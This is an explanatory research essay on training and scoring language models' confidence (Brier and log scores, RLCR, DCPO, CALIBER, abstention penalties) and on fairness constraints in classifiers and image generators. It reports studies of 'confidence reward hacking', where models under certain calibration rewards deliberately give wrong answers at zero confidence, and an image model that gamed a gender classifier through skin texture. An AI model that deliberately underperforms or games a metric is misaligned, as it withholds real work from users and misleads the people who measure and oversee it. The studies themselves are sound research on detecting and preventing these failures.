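The Brier score of an answer is $(q-a)^2$, the squared gap between confidence and outcome, and lower is better. It needs only one answer and a check of whether that answer was right. If the answer has a probability $p$ of being right, the expected score is

$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = (q-p)^2 + p(1-p),$$

which is lowest when $q = p$, as a proper scoring rule requires. The log loss, $-a\log q - (1-a)\log(1-q)$, is also proper. The plain gap $|q-a|$ is not. At $p=0.6$ its expected value is $0.6 - 0.2q$, so a model would do best by claiming 100%.

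Now take the average over all of a model's answers. Let $p_q$ be the share of right answers among those with stated confidence $q$, and $\bar p$ the overall accuracy. Applying the formula above at each confidence level, and using $\mathbb{E}[p_q^2] = \bar p^2 + \text{Var}(p_q)$, gives

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(q-a)^2\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[(q-p_q)^2\big] - \text{Var}(p_q) + \bar p(1-\bar p).$$

The squared gap between $q$ and $p_q$ is miscalibration. The variance of $p_q$ is discrimination, or how well the model's confidence separates answers that are likely to be right from answers that aren't. The remaining term depends only on accuracy.

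For example, suppose a model is right on 90% of easy questions and 30% of hard ones, and half the questions are easy.

| Stated confidence | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% on every question | 0 | 0.50 | 0.24 |
| 90% on easy questions, 30% on hard ones | 0 | 0.81 | 0.15 |
| 100% on easy questions, 0% on hard ones | 0.20 | 0.81 | 0.20 |

The first two rows have the same ECE, and the last two have the same AUROC because AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences. The Brier score is different for all three.

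The Brier score needs no bins, and opposite errors don't offset each other in it. If a model overstates its chance of being correct by 20 percentage points on half its answers and understates it by 20 points on the other half, the errors still add 0.04 to its score.

### How post-training damages calibration

Pretraining already uses a proper scoring rule, since models learn to predict the next token by minimising log loss. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) therefore predicts that pretrained models should be calibrated about the meaning of their answers, at least when they answer without step-by-step reasoning. Results from three versions of a seven-billion-parameter Mistral model fit this prediction. The pretrained and supervised fine-tuned versions were fairly well calibrated. The version further trained with direct preference optimization, which learns from pairs of preferred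 and rejected responses and doesn't use a proper loss, was significantly miscalibrated.

OpenAI had reported the same pattern in its 2023 GPT-4 technical report, where the pretrained model was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions and the post-trained model was much less so. *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator* (2025) reported an ECE of 21.2% for GPT-4o. Rescaling GPT-4o's confidence using a pretrained model as a guide reduced the ECE to 7.0% without any labels, so the scale of the confidence scores probably caused much of the error.

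Reinforcement learning on correctness rewards a lucky guess as much as a correct answer the model was sure of. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) trained a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model this way on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from two paragraphs. They removed some of the needed paragraphs to make many questions hard to answer. The trained model was right 63% of the time, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.37, a Brier score of 0.37 and an AUROC of 0.50. These results are consistent with a model that claims nearly 100% confidence in every answer, since its calibration error would then roughly equal its error rate.

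The ECE on HotpotQA had been worse before training, at 0.53. It fell because accuracy rose from 40% to 63% while confidence stayed near the top of the scale. On six other datasets, accuracy barely changed and the ECE rose from 0.40 to 0.46. Finlay and colleagues saw a bigger rise on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, from 0.25 to 0.40 for their 30-billion-parameter model and from 0.42 to 0.61 for a 7-billion-parameter one. The ECE can therefore fall on the training task only because the model's accuracy has moved closer to its excessive confidence.

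In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) found that Qwen3-8B's average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98 during GRPO training. They argue that the objective itself causes this, since the expected reward is highest when the model puts all its probability on one correct response. But their appendix shows that any mixture of correct responses gets the same expected reward, so the correctness reward allows the model to collapse onto one response but doesn't require it. Similarly, a correctness reward allows a mix of languages to drift.

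### When giving up pays better than trying

Rewarding the model only for a low Brier score, the obvious repair, encourages it to give answers it knows are wrong. If a model has a 60% chance of being right and states 60% confidence, its expected reward is $-0.6 \times 0.4 = -0.24$. If it gives an answer that is certain to be wrong and states 0% confidence, its reward is 0, the best possible. In general, a model that has probability $p$ of being right and reports it honestly has an expected reward of $-p(1-p)$, so giving up earns a higher reward on every question where the model has any doubt.

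Damani and colleagues add a reward for correctness, in a method they call RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards):

$$R = a - (q-a)^2.$$

Honest effort now earns $p - p(1-p) = p^2$ on average. This is positive whenever the model has any chance of success, and it grows with ability, so the best policy is to choose the answer most likely to be right and state its true probability. But the size of the calibration term matters. The table gives the expected reward for honest effort under four reward functions. Giving up earns 0 under all of them.

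| Chance of being right | Brier only | Correctness + Brier (RLCR) | Correctness + 2 × Brier | Correctness + log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | −0.16 | 0.04 | −0.12 | −0.30 |
| 40% | −0.24 | 0.16 | −0.08 | −0.27 |
| 60% | −0.24 | 0.36 | 0.12 | −0.07 |
| 80% | −0.16 | 0.64 | 0.48 | 0.30 |

Doubling the Brier term gives a model a higher expected reward for giving up on any question it has less than a 50% chance of answering correctly. With the log score, the threshold is about 65%.

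On HotpotQA, RLCR cut the ECE from 0.37 to 0.03, with an accuracy of 62.1%, against 63.0% for training on correctness alone. On the six other datasets, its ECE was 0.21, less than half that of the correctness-only model. Most of the gain was in calibration rather than discrimination. The Brier score on HotpotQA fell from 0.37 to 0.21, but a model with the same accuracy that always stated 62% confidence would have scored 0.235. Better separation of correct answers from incorrect ones therefore accounted for only about 0.025 of the drop, although the AUROC rose to 0.69.

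Damani and colleagues proved that RLCR's reward gives no incentive to fail, but they didn't demonstrate that models would exploit a reward that does. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, did so a year later, and named the behaviour confidence reward hacking. They consider any scheme that pays $f(q)$ for a right answer and $g(q)$ for a wrong one, and set three conditions for a scheme that can't be gamed in this way:

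1. More confidence raises the reward for a right answer and lowers it for a wrong one.
2. Stating the true probability maximises the expected reward.
3. That maximum rises with the probability of being right.

The last condition only needs to be checked at zero confidence. With honest confidence, the expected reward is $V(p) = p f(p) + (1-p) g(p)$. Because honesty is optimal, a small change in the stated confidence has no first-order effect on the expected reward, so the slope is $V'(p) = f(p) - g(p)$. Since $f$ rises and $g$ falls, this gap is smallest at zero confidence. A proper scheme therefore meets the condition as long as a right answer with zero confidence earns at least as much as a wrong one. Under the Brier score alone, the right answer earns −1 and the wrong one earns 0, so the condition fails. RLCR's correctness reward raises the −1 to 0, which is just enough, but doubling the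 Brier term lowers it to −1 again.

Tan and colleagues trained a three-billion-parameter Qwen model under these rewards. The HotpotQA columns use their own version of the dataset, which omits two randomly chosen paragraphs from each question. All figures are accuracies.

| Reward | HotpotQA, easy | HotpotQA, medium | HotpotQA, hard | DeepMath, easy | BigMath, hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% | 53.1% | 32.3% |
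| Brier only | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Correctness + Brier (RLCR) | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% | 51.1% | 31.2% |
| Correctness + 2 × Brier | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% | 0.0% | 31.9% |
| Correctness + log score | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% | 0.0% | 27.5% |

The log loss alone also drove accuracy to almost nothing. With the doubled Brier term, the HotpotQA model lost about a sixth of its correct answers on easy questions and more than half on hard ones, as the theory suggests. It sometimes answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. That is arguably the right reply when the necessary paragraphs are missing, but the incentive to stop trying whenever its chance of being right fell below one half was an unintended result of the weight on the Brier term.

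The other two datasets fit the theory less well. On hard BigMath problems the model was right only a third of the time, so it often had reason to give up, yet it kept trying. On DeepMath it gave up on everything, including problems it could probably have solved more often than not. Perhaps giving up on hard DeepMath problems spread to easy ones through the shared parameters, while on BigMath the model never happened to discover the strategy. Tan and colleagues leave open when hacking appears. We can work out from the reward what a model could gain by failing, but we have to train the model to find out whether it learns to do so.

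The log score is usable when its weight is small and extreme confidences are ruled out. Tan and colleagues multiplied it by about 0.19, which satisfies the conditions for confidences above 1/203, and accuracy held up on all the datasets. Meeting the conditions wasn't always enough to maintain accuracy, since one hybrid of the Brier and log scores satisfies all three but reached only 33.1% on easy DeepMath problems.

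Proper schemes also differ in how they penalise errors in a stated probability. The Brier score penalises overstating a probability by 20 points as much as understating it by 20, while other proper schemes penalise one more than the other. A perfectly trained model would be calibrated under any of them, but real models are imperfectly trained, and their errors mostly leaned towards the side that the scheme penalised less. If overconfidence is the more dangerous error, the developer can choose a scheme that penalises it more than underconfidence.

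### Whether accuracy and calibration conflict

RLCR does not preserve accuracy in every study. Ma and colleagues found that it averaged 56.5% on five sets of competition and textbook mathematics problems, compared with 60.4% for GRPO. Part of the difference comes from the prompt, because the GRPO model's accuracy fell to 57.4% when the prompt also asked for a confidence, which it had not been trained to give. The largest gaps were also on small test sets. On AIME 2024, GRPO scored 40.0% and RLCR 32.8%, a difference of about two of the 30 problems. But RLCR also scored lower than GRPO on most sets with Qwen3-14B, and three to five points lower on two of three programming benchmarks.

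Ma and colleagues attribute this to a conflict between gradients. They define a model's confidence on a prompt as an average over its responses, $\text{Conf} = \mathbb{E}[\phi(y)]$, where $\phi(y)$ is the confidence attached to response $y$. If the model is overconfident, improving calibration means lowering this average, so training makes the more confident responses rarer. If the more confident responses are also more often right, accuracy goes down. Formally, they show that the inner product of the two gradients (measured in a geometry suited to probability distributions) is

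$$-\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial c}\,\text{Cov}\big(R(y), \phi(y)\big),$$

where $\ell$ is the calibration loss, $c$ is the model's confidence and $R(y)$ is 1 for a right response. The result is negative when the model is overconfident and the covariance is positive.

The derivation treats the model's accuracy as a constant. In their calibration objective, though, accuracy is the target that confidence has to match, and it depends on the same parameters. An overconfident model can close the gap by becoming less confident or by becoming more accurate, and the proof drops the part of the gradient that rewards the second. Take the squared gap between confidence and accuracy $p$ as the loss, which satisfies all of their assumptions. With the missing part restored, the inner product becomes

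$$2(\text{Conf} - p)\;p(1-p)\;(1-\Delta),$$

where $\Delta$ is the average confidence of right responses minus that of wrong ones. Since $\Delta$ can't exceed 1, the product is never negative for an overconfident model, and the conflict disappears.

RLCR's reward shows this more simply. If a model states 90% confidence on everything, the Brier term subtracts 0.01 for a right answer and 0.81 for a wrong one, which adds to the incentive to be right. The term favours wrong answers only when confidence is below one half, and there the correctness reward outweighs it. The assumption about covariance is also doubtful for these models. After GRPO training, the stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.53 on average and 0.475 on one benchmark, so the relation between confidence and correctness that the conflict depends on was almost absent.

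Ma and colleagues' proposed remedy, DCPO (decoupled calibration policy optimization), may still be a good one. The model writes its reasoning and answer, then a marker, then its confidence. The advantage from the correctness reward applies only to the tokens before the marker, and the advantage from the calibration reward applies only to those after it. Rewarding a low confidence therefore no longer reinforces the bad reasoning that came before it.

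| Method | Average accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO, asked for a confidence | 57.4% | 0.372 |
| RLCR | 56.5% | 0.139 |
| DCPO | 60.8% | 0.128 |
| DCPO without separate advantages | 57.3% | 0.258 |

DCPO is hardly better calibrated than RLCR, but it is four points more accurate, and the last row suggests that this gain comes from separating the advantages. GRPO's normalisation could explain why. When all eight responses to a problem are wrong, the correctness reward cancels out and only differences in the confidence reward remain. Dividing by the standard deviation then scales these differences up to the same spread as the rewards on any other problem. Without separation, the resulting updates also affect the reasoning. Tan and colleagues and Finlay and colleagues both left out this division, and on the tasks they trained for, RLCR's reward lowered accuracy by at most about two points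 in nearly every case. Nobody has tested this explanation directly.

### Scoring confidence against one answer or the whole group

The target for a model's stated confidence can be either the result of its own answer (0 or 1) or the share of right answers in the rollout group. If five of eight responses to a problem are right, the group-level target is 0.625 for all eight. Under a squared-error reward, a model that predicts from the question alone should state the same probability with either target, since both average to its true success rate. The group average is much less noisy, with a variance of $p(1-p)/G$ for a group of $G$ responses instead of $p(1-p)$. But it is the same for right and wrong answers, so it doesn't reward the model for detecting mistakes in its own working.

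DCPO's confidence target gives equal weight to the group average and the individual result. Using only the group average raised the ECE from 0.128 to 0.209, and using only individual results lowered accuracy from 60.8% to 58.7%. The reward is the negative absolute gap between the model's confidence and this mixed target. Tan and colleagues point out that the absolute gap is not a proper score. Suppose the success rate on a problem is 60% and the model can't tell its right answers from its wrong ones. The mixed target is 0.8 for a right answer and 0.3 for a wrong one, so the model gets the highest expected reward by stating 80% confidence. At a success rate of 40%, it should state 20%. Ma and colleagues' proof that their method gives calibrated confidence assumes a strictly proper scoring rule, so it doesn't cover the reward they used.

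Finlay and colleagues argue that the right target depends on when the model states its confidence. Before reasoning, the model has only the question to go on, so the target should be how often it solves such questions, which is the group average. Afterwards it also has its reasoning and answer as evidence, so the target should be whether that particular answer was right. Their method, CALIBER, trains the model to state its confidence at both points, with a separate target for each. The table compares CALIBER with simplified versions of earlier methods under one training setup. The mathematics problems resemble the training data, unlike the GPQA questions. ECE and AUROC refer to the confidence stated after answering, if there is one.

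| Confidence stated | Target | Maths, 7B: ECE | Maths, 7B: AUROC | Maths, 30B: ECE | Maths, 30B: AUROC | GPQA, 30B: ECE | GPQA, 30B: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After (correctness reward only) | none | 0.211 | 0.502 | 0.162 | 0.528 | 0.400 | 59.9% |
| After (RLCR) | own answer | 0.092 | 0.753 | 0.029 | 0.807 | 0.130 | 42.8% |
| After | group | 0.079 | 0.793 | 0.039 | 0.787 | 0.090 | 58.8% |
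| Before | group | 0.070 | 0.681 | 0.023 | 0.508 | 0.190 | 61.4% |
| After (DCPO's target) | equal mix | 0.059 | 0.780 | 0.027 | 0.811 | 0.100 | 55.7% |
| Both (CALIBER) | one each | 0.028 | 0.806 | 0.022 | 0.797 | 0.025 | 58.0% |

CALIBER has the lowest ECE in every column. On the Brier score, which also measures discrimination, RLCR scored slightly better than CALIBER on mathematics at 30 billion parameters (0.110 against 0.115). The group average worked better than expected as a target for confidence stated after answering. AUROC over a whole test set mostly reflects whether a model can tell easy questions from hard ones, and training on the group average teaches that well.

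To test the matching, Finlay and colleagues swapped the two targets. On mathematics, the swap made no real difference to the smaller model (an ECE of 0.024 against 0.028) but hurt the larger one (0.087 against 0.022). On all three datasets unlike the training data, the swapped version was worse calibrated at both sizes. The two versions also used different rewards early in training, so the comparison isn't entirely clean. CALIBER needed that early phase because every response in a group shares one group-level target. If the model's initial estimates hardly vary, their rewards hardly vary either, and the other rewards outweigh them. When Finlay and colleagues trained everything together from the start, the initial estimates collapsed to a handful of values. They therefore trained the initial confidence alone for 400 of the smaller model's 500 steps.

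The most worrying result in the table is RLCR's accuracy on GPQA, which was 17 points below the correctness-only model's, though the two were within a point of each other on the training task. A developer who checked accuracy only on mathematics would have missed this gap. Calibration doesn't always transfer either. On SimpleQA, a set of obscure factual questions that the smaller model got right 5% of the time, even the lowest ECE of any method, CALIBER's, was 0.30.

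### Keeping the answers out of the calibration objective

Calibration training can't change a model's answers if they are generated beforehand and held fixed. In *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty*, Jenane, Walha and colleagues (2026) generated answers with a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model, then trained a small adapter only to judge how likely each answer was to be wrong. Training can't improve a Brier reward by making the answers wrong in this setup, so the reward needs no correctness term. They compared this reward with a softer target, which they made by sampling several answers to each question, measuring how widely the meanings varied, and using held-out labels to convert that spread into a probability of error.

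The soft target gave an ECE of 7.2% on trivia questions, against 15.7% for the Brier reward. On grade-school mathematics, which wasn't in the training data, the soft target gave 3.2% and the Brier reward 33.3%. The AUROCs were nearly equal, so the soft target improved the level of the probabilities but not their ranking. Like DCPO, the method rewards a small absolute gap. This does no harm here because each question has one fixed target, so the best response is to state that target. However, the experiment covers only one model, and the Brier reward generalised far worse than it did for Damani and colleagues.

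Yu, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward*, instead train the answers themselves, so the model doesn't need to be asked for its confidence. They found that an RLCR-trained model gave different confidences to answers that meant the same thing. Their method measures confidence by how much repeated samples agree in meaning. It rewards correct responses for agreeing with the other responses in the rollout group and incorrect ones for disagreeing.

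This agreement reward has its own version of the giving-up problem. If a share $\alpha$ of the group is right, its average is

$$\alpha\,\bar p_C + (1-\alpha)(1-\bar p_I),$$

where $\bar p_C$ and $\bar p_I$ are the average rates at which right and wrong responses agree with the others. When $\alpha$ is near zero, a model can earn almost the full reward by being wrong in a different way each time. Yu and colleagues therefore add a correctness reward and raise the weight of the agreement term only as training proceeds. For a Llama model with eight billion parameters, the average ECE over four datasets fell from 0.17 to 0.11 and AUROC rose from 0.75 to 0.83. Accuracy on the training task was 27.0%, against 30.8% with correctness alone. Anyone who wants the confidence also has to pay for several samples per question.

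### Scoring abstention

Many applications need the model to answer when it is likely enough to be right and otherwise to say that it doesn't know, rather than to give a probability. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) attributes confident errors partly to benchmarks that score both a wrong answer and "I don't know" as zero, so that guessing can only help. The paper proposes giving 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and $t$ for abstaining. Answering then has the higher expected score only if the chance of being right exceeds $t$. An equivalent version still gives 1 for a right answer but gives 0 for abstaining and subtracts $L = t/(1-t)$ for an error, so a threshold of 75% corresponds to a penalty of 3.

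They also want the prompt to state the scoring rule, since a wrong guess about the load limit of a lift matters more than one about an acronym. A model can then guess less readily when errors matter more, as students do when an exam deducts marks for wrong answers.

A single threshold tests only whether the model knows which side of it an answer falls on. Averaging over thresholds recovers a full confidence score. Stating confidence $q$ is equivalent to answering at every threshold below $q$ and abstaining at every threshold above it. If threshold $t$ has weight $w(t)$, Tan and colleagues show, the rewards for right and wrong answers are

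$$f(q) = \int_0^q w(t)\,dt, \qquad g(q) = -\int_0^q w(t)\,\frac{t}{1-t}\,dt,$$

and any such scheme is proper and gives no incentive to fail. With $w(t) = 2(1-t)$, the integrals are $1-(1-q)^2$ and $-q^2$, which is exactly RLCR's reward. A developer who cares most about high-stakes decisions could put more weight on high thresholds.

Kalai and colleagues tested a simple safeguard under different scoring rules. The model answers a question twice and abstains if the two answers disagree. They used the 4,326 questions of SimpleQA and four leading models of late 2025: Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. The safeguard lowered every model's accuracy. Gemini 3 Pro fell from 71% to 61%, because some of the discarded answers were right. With a penalty of 1 for errors, however, the safeguard raised its score from 0.43 to 0.52. Stating that penalty in the prompt also helped, even without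 the safeguard, and raised GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.18.

At penalties of 3 and 9, all four models scored below zero without the safeguard, so they would have done better by abstaining on every question. The prompts stated the penalty for an error, and the models abstained more as it rose, but not nearly enough. The experiment changed only the prompts and scoring, not the models' training. Kalai and colleagues also acknowledge that people rarely state a threshold when they ask a question, so a deployed model would usually have to estimate how much an error matters.

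## Using fairness statistics as training constraints

A model can be well calibrated overall and still be overconfident about one group of people and underconfident about another. Researchers studied such differences long before chatbots, mostly in classifiers, models that make yes/no decisions. They defined fairness using statistics such as each group's approval rate, then trained classifiers under constraints on those statistics. Their work includes some of the best-documented ways a model can meet an aggregate objective badly.

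### Three definitions of group fairness

Suppose a bank uses a model to estimate how likely applicants are to repay a loan. The model gives every applicant a score of either 80% or 20%, and the bank lends to anyone with a score of at least 50%. Groups A and B each have 100 applicants, of whom 50 in A and 32 in B would repay. A table that compares the bank's decisions with the true outcomes is called a confusion matrix.

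| | A, would repay | A, would default | B, would repay | B, would default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score 80%, gets a loan | 40 | 10 | 16 | 4 |
| Score 20%, gets no loan | 10 | 40 | 16 | 64 |

*Demographic parity* requires the bank to approve the same share of each group. The bank violates it here by approving 50% of group A and 20% of group B.

*Equalized odds* requires approval rates to be equal across groups among people who would repay, and also among people who would default. The bank doesn't meet this requirement either. Among people who would repay, it lends to 80% of group A but only 50% of group B. Among people who would default, it lends to 20% of group A and 6% of group B.

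*Calibration within groups* requires each score to match the actual repayment rate in each group. The scores here meet this requirement, since in both groups 80% of high scorers and 20% of low scorers would repay.

For a chatbot, demographic parity could mean refusing speakers of two dialects equally often. Equalized odds would mean refusing the two groups equally often on harmless requests, and also on harmful ones.

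### Why the definitions conflict

No better choice of scores would fix the example completely. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved that calibration within groups generally conflicts with a version of equalized odds for scores. Their version requires people who would repay to have the same average score $y$ in both groups, and people who would default to have the same average score $x$. If a group's scores are calibrated, their overall average equals the group's base rate $p$, the share who would repay. So in each group

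$$p = p\,y + (1-p)\,x, \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad p = \frac{x}{1-y+x}.$$

If $x$ and $y$ are the same in both groups, $p$ must be the same too. The only exception is $y = 1$ and $x = 0$, where the model predicts every outcome perfectly and the fraction is undefined. Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that scores can approximately meet all the conditions only if the base rates are nearly equal or the predictions are nearly perfect.

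The theorem grew out of a dispute over COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to estimate whether defendants will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica found that black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as comparable white defendants to have a high-risk rating. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that a high-risk rating was equally accurate for both groups. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that both findings could be true. Let PPV be the share of people rated high-risk who reoffend, FNR the share of reoffenders whom the tool misses, and FPR the share of non-reoffenders whom it rates high-risk. Counting the people in each cell of the confusion matrix gives

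$$\text{FPR} = \frac{p}{1-p}\cdot\frac{1-\text{PPV}}{\text{PPV}}\cdot(1-\text{FNR}).$$

In the Florida data that Chouldechova used, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. By the formula, if positive predictive value (PPV) and the false negative rate were the same for both groups, the false positive rate would be 1.6 times as high for black defendants as for white defendants. Adjusting the tool can shift this imbalance between false positives and false negatives but can't remove it while PPV stays equal.

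The conflict is less severe than people sometimes claim. *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* (2023) points out that scores can be calibrated within groups while the decisions based on them have equal error rates. In the loan example, the bank could keep the scores but lend to a random 68% of group A's high scorers, all of group B's high scorers and a random 8% of group B's low scorers. It would then lend to 54% of the people who would repay and 14% of those who would default, in both groups. But applicants with the same score would have different chances of a loan depending on their group.

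### Training under a rate constraint

A developer who wants demographic parity can ask for the most accurate classifier whose approval rate is the same in every group. Write $r_a$ for the approval rate in group $a$ and $r$ for the overall rate. As in the smallest-change problem, the standard method adds each constraint to the objective with a multiplier, which gives a function called the Lagrangian:

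$$L(h,\lambda) = \text{error}(h) + \sum_a \lambda_a\,(r_a - r),$$

where $h$ is the classifier. The multiplier $\lambda_a$ works like a price on approving members of group $a$. Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2018), in *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification*, find the right prices by repeating three steps:

1. Train a classifier at the current prices.
2. Compare each group's approval rate with the overall rate.
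3. Raise the price for groups whose rate is too high and lower it for groups whose rate is too low.

The result is a mixture of the classifiers from all the rounds, and one of them is chosen at random to make each decision. The mixture can achieve a rate that no single classifier achieves.

With the Lagrange multipliers fixed, the Lagrangian splits into a separate loss for each person, so any training method that accepts per-example losses can minimise it. With two groups of equal size, the method adds $\delta$ to the loss for approving anyone in the group with too many approvals, and subtracts $\delta$ for the other group. If an ordinary mistake has a loss of 1 and $\delta$ is 0.2, the best policy approves members of the first group when their chance of repaying is above 60%, and members of the second when it is above 40%. Everyone in a group gets the same adjustment, so only decisions near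 the old threshold of 50% change.

The method handles demographic parity, equalized odds and many other definitions, but not calibration. As Agarwal and colleagues explain, each constraint has to average over a fixed set of people, such as all members of group A or only those who would repay. Calibration averages over everyone with a given predicted score, and that set changes as the classifier changes. This is another reason to train calibration with a per-example score.

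They tested the method on four public data sets, including COMPAS and a census data set used to predict income. Almost every method they compared removed much of the disparity with little loss of accuracy, although the error rate rose more on Dutch census data. Their method matched or beat the alternatives. Reweighting the examples once, before training, often left a substantial disparity because it didn't adjust the weights when the trained classifier missed the target.

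Equal rates in the training data don't guarantee equal rates for new people. Agarwal and colleagues prove a bound on how much a model can violate the fairness constraint on new data. The bound typically shrinks with the square root of a group's size, so it is ten times as large for a group with a hundredth as many examples. *FIFA* (2022) combines their method with a training loss designed to make fairness carry over better to new data.

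Goh, Cotter and colleagues (2016), in *Satisfying Real-world Goals with Dataset Constraints*, had already used multipliers to constrain rates on several data sets at once. On the census data, which contained about six times as many high-earning men as high-earning women, they required the model's rates of positive predictions to meet the "80% rule" from US law, which says one group's rate must be at least 80% of the other's. At any given level of fairness, their classifier was more accurate than one trained with an earlier method that constrained a correlation instead of the rate itself.

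Goh and colleagues also used a capped loss, which limits how much any one example can contribute to the rate and therefore how much it can compensate for others. Many classifiers instead train on the hinge loss, which keeps growing as a prediction gets worse. One very bad prediction can then count as much as ten slightly bad ones, so the total is a poor measure of how many predictions are wrong.

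Multipliers also differ from rewards based on the current gap, like those Kulkarni and colleagues used to preserve a language model's mix of languages. A gap-based reward disappears when the rate reaches its target, so if the correctness reward favours Chinese, some gap has to remain to offset it. A multiplier keeps growing until the gap closes, then stays at the level that keeps it closed. Developers also use multipliers to limit a language model's average harm.

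### Group ratios in image models

In *Men Also Like Shopping*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017) studied models that describe pictures in words. In one training set, 33% of the people cooking were men, but a trained model labelled only 16% of the cooks in new pictures as men. On average, the models exaggerated imbalances in the training data by about four percentage points on test pictures.

Zhao and colleagues constrained the models' predictions for the test set as a whole, without changing the models' weights. For each activity or object, the predicted share of men had to stay within five percentage points of the share in the training data. Their algorithm labels every picture separately, checks the ratios, adjusts each activity's scores for "man" and "woman", and repeats this up to 100 times.

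| | Ratios outside the margin | Average exaggeration | Accuracy measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activities, before | 149 | 0.042 | 24.14% |
| Activities, after | 102 | 0.025 | 24.01% |
| Objects, before | 38 | 0.040 | 45.40% |
| Objects, after | 16 | 0.021 | 45.38% |

The accuracy figures are reassuring but not conclusive, because they also cover everything else in the picture and could hide some gender labels that went from right to wrong. The adjustment is the same for every picture of an activity and flips the labels the model is least sure of. If the model confidently mistakes a man for a woman because he is cooking, he will stay mislabelled. The target also preserves any imbalance in the training data.

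In *Finetuning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models for Fairness*, Shen, Du and colleagues (2023) changed the weights of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, and chose their own targets. Their method turns a target distribution into per-example targets. Suppose the model generates 24 images of nurses and a classifier labels 20 as women and four as men, while the target is an even split. The method repeatedly draws 24 labels at random from the target distribution and assigns them to the images with the smallest possible total change from the classifier's predictions. It uses a label as an image's training target only if the image gets that label in at least 80% of the draws. In this example, the four men and the six least female-looking of the other images get the label "male", the ten most female-looking images get "female", and the remaining four get no label.

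A second loss keeps each new image similar to the one the original model would have generated from the same random starting point. Its weight is largest for images that already match their label and smallest for faces that need to change. A third loss keeps faces realistic.

Shen and colleagues trained on 1,000 occupations and tested on 50 others. Each gap in the table is the difference between two groups' shares of an occupation's images, averaged over all pairs of groups and over the occupations. "Older" means about 40 or over.

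| Constraints during training | Gender gap | Race gap | Gap for gender and race combined | Older faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.67 | 0.42 | 0.21 | 20.2% |
| Gender | 0.23 | 0.44 | 0.20 | |
| Race | 0.74 | 0.12 | 0.14 | |
| Gender and race | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 14.7% |
| Gender, race and age (25% older) | 0.15 | 0.09 | 0.06 | 24.8% |

A gender gap of 0.67 corresponds to a split of about 84% to 16%, and a gap of 0.23 to about 62% to 38%. Because the gender test used 60 images per occupation, even a perfect sampler would show a gap of about 0.10, so training removed most of the avoidable gap.

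Later methods often steer the image while the model generates it, without retraining. *Inference-Time Attribute Distribution Alignment for Unconditional Diffusion* (2026) takes this approach and cites *Balancing Act* (2024) and *FairGen* (2025), which also guide generation towards a chosen distribution. Among language models, the closest counterpart is a medical model that Huang and colleagues trained to produce a chosen ratio of women to men among the patients it describes.

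### Side effects of constraining a group rate

In the image results, attributes that were not constrained also shifted. Training on race alone raised the gender gap from 0.67 to 0.74, and training on gender and race cut the share of older faces by more than a quarter. Both changes are small compared with the variation between occupations, so chance may explain part of them. But the side-effect formula for the smallest change would predict fewer older faces if, for example, the original model tended to draw men as older than women and training replaced some of the men.

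Adding a constraint on age solved that problem, but only because Shen and colleagues knew to look for it. They applied the age target separately within each combination of gender and race. They warn that the model could otherwise have met the 25% target overall by drawing young white women and old black men.

The choice of which weights to train also mattered. Shen and colleagues measured a gender gap of 0.22 after training the part of the model that draws the image, and 0.23 after training the part that reads the prompt. But when they trained the part that draws the image, some faces that the classifier counted as one gender looked like the other to a person. The model had lowered the measured gap partly by changing skin texture and other details that influence the classifier, which only someone looking at the images could tell. Shen and colleagues therefore recommend training the part that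 reads the prompt. Even then, the lead author noticed some less natural faces and a poorer likeness of the rapper Snoop Dogg, though this was one person's judgement of a small set of images.

Accuracy alone may also not show how many predictions change when one model replaces another. Goh and colleagues imagine replacing a classifier that is 70% accurate with one that is 75% accurate. The two might disagree on only 5% of cases, or on as many as 55% if the new one corrects 30% and gets wrong 25% that the old one got right. The researchers call this rate of disagreement churn, and constrain it like any other rate, using unlabelled examples. On a Google problem of predicting whether to show users part of an interface, a classifier trained with this constraint had lower churn and higher accuracy than an ordinary classifier with an adjusted threshold.

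### Equal rates without fair treatment

Demographic parity constrains how many members of a group a classifier approves, but not which ones. *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) describes three ways this goes wrong.

- **Choosing the wrong people by mistake.** Suppose one group steers its most talented students towards engineering, and everyone else steers theirs towards finance. An employer who recruits finance graduates at equal rates from both will get the less talented members of the first group.
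- **Choosing the wrong people on purpose.** An employer can interview unqualified members of a minority to meet a quota, then use their failure to justify discrimination later.
- **Targeting part of a group.** An advertiser can show an advertisement equally often to both groups, but choose interested people in one and uninterested people in the other. Almost everyone who clicks will then belong to the first group.

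Equalized odds addresses part of this problem by requiring that people who would repay have the same chance of approval in each group. This prevents a lender from choosing carefully in one group and at random in the other. But the developer then needs labels showing who would have repaid.

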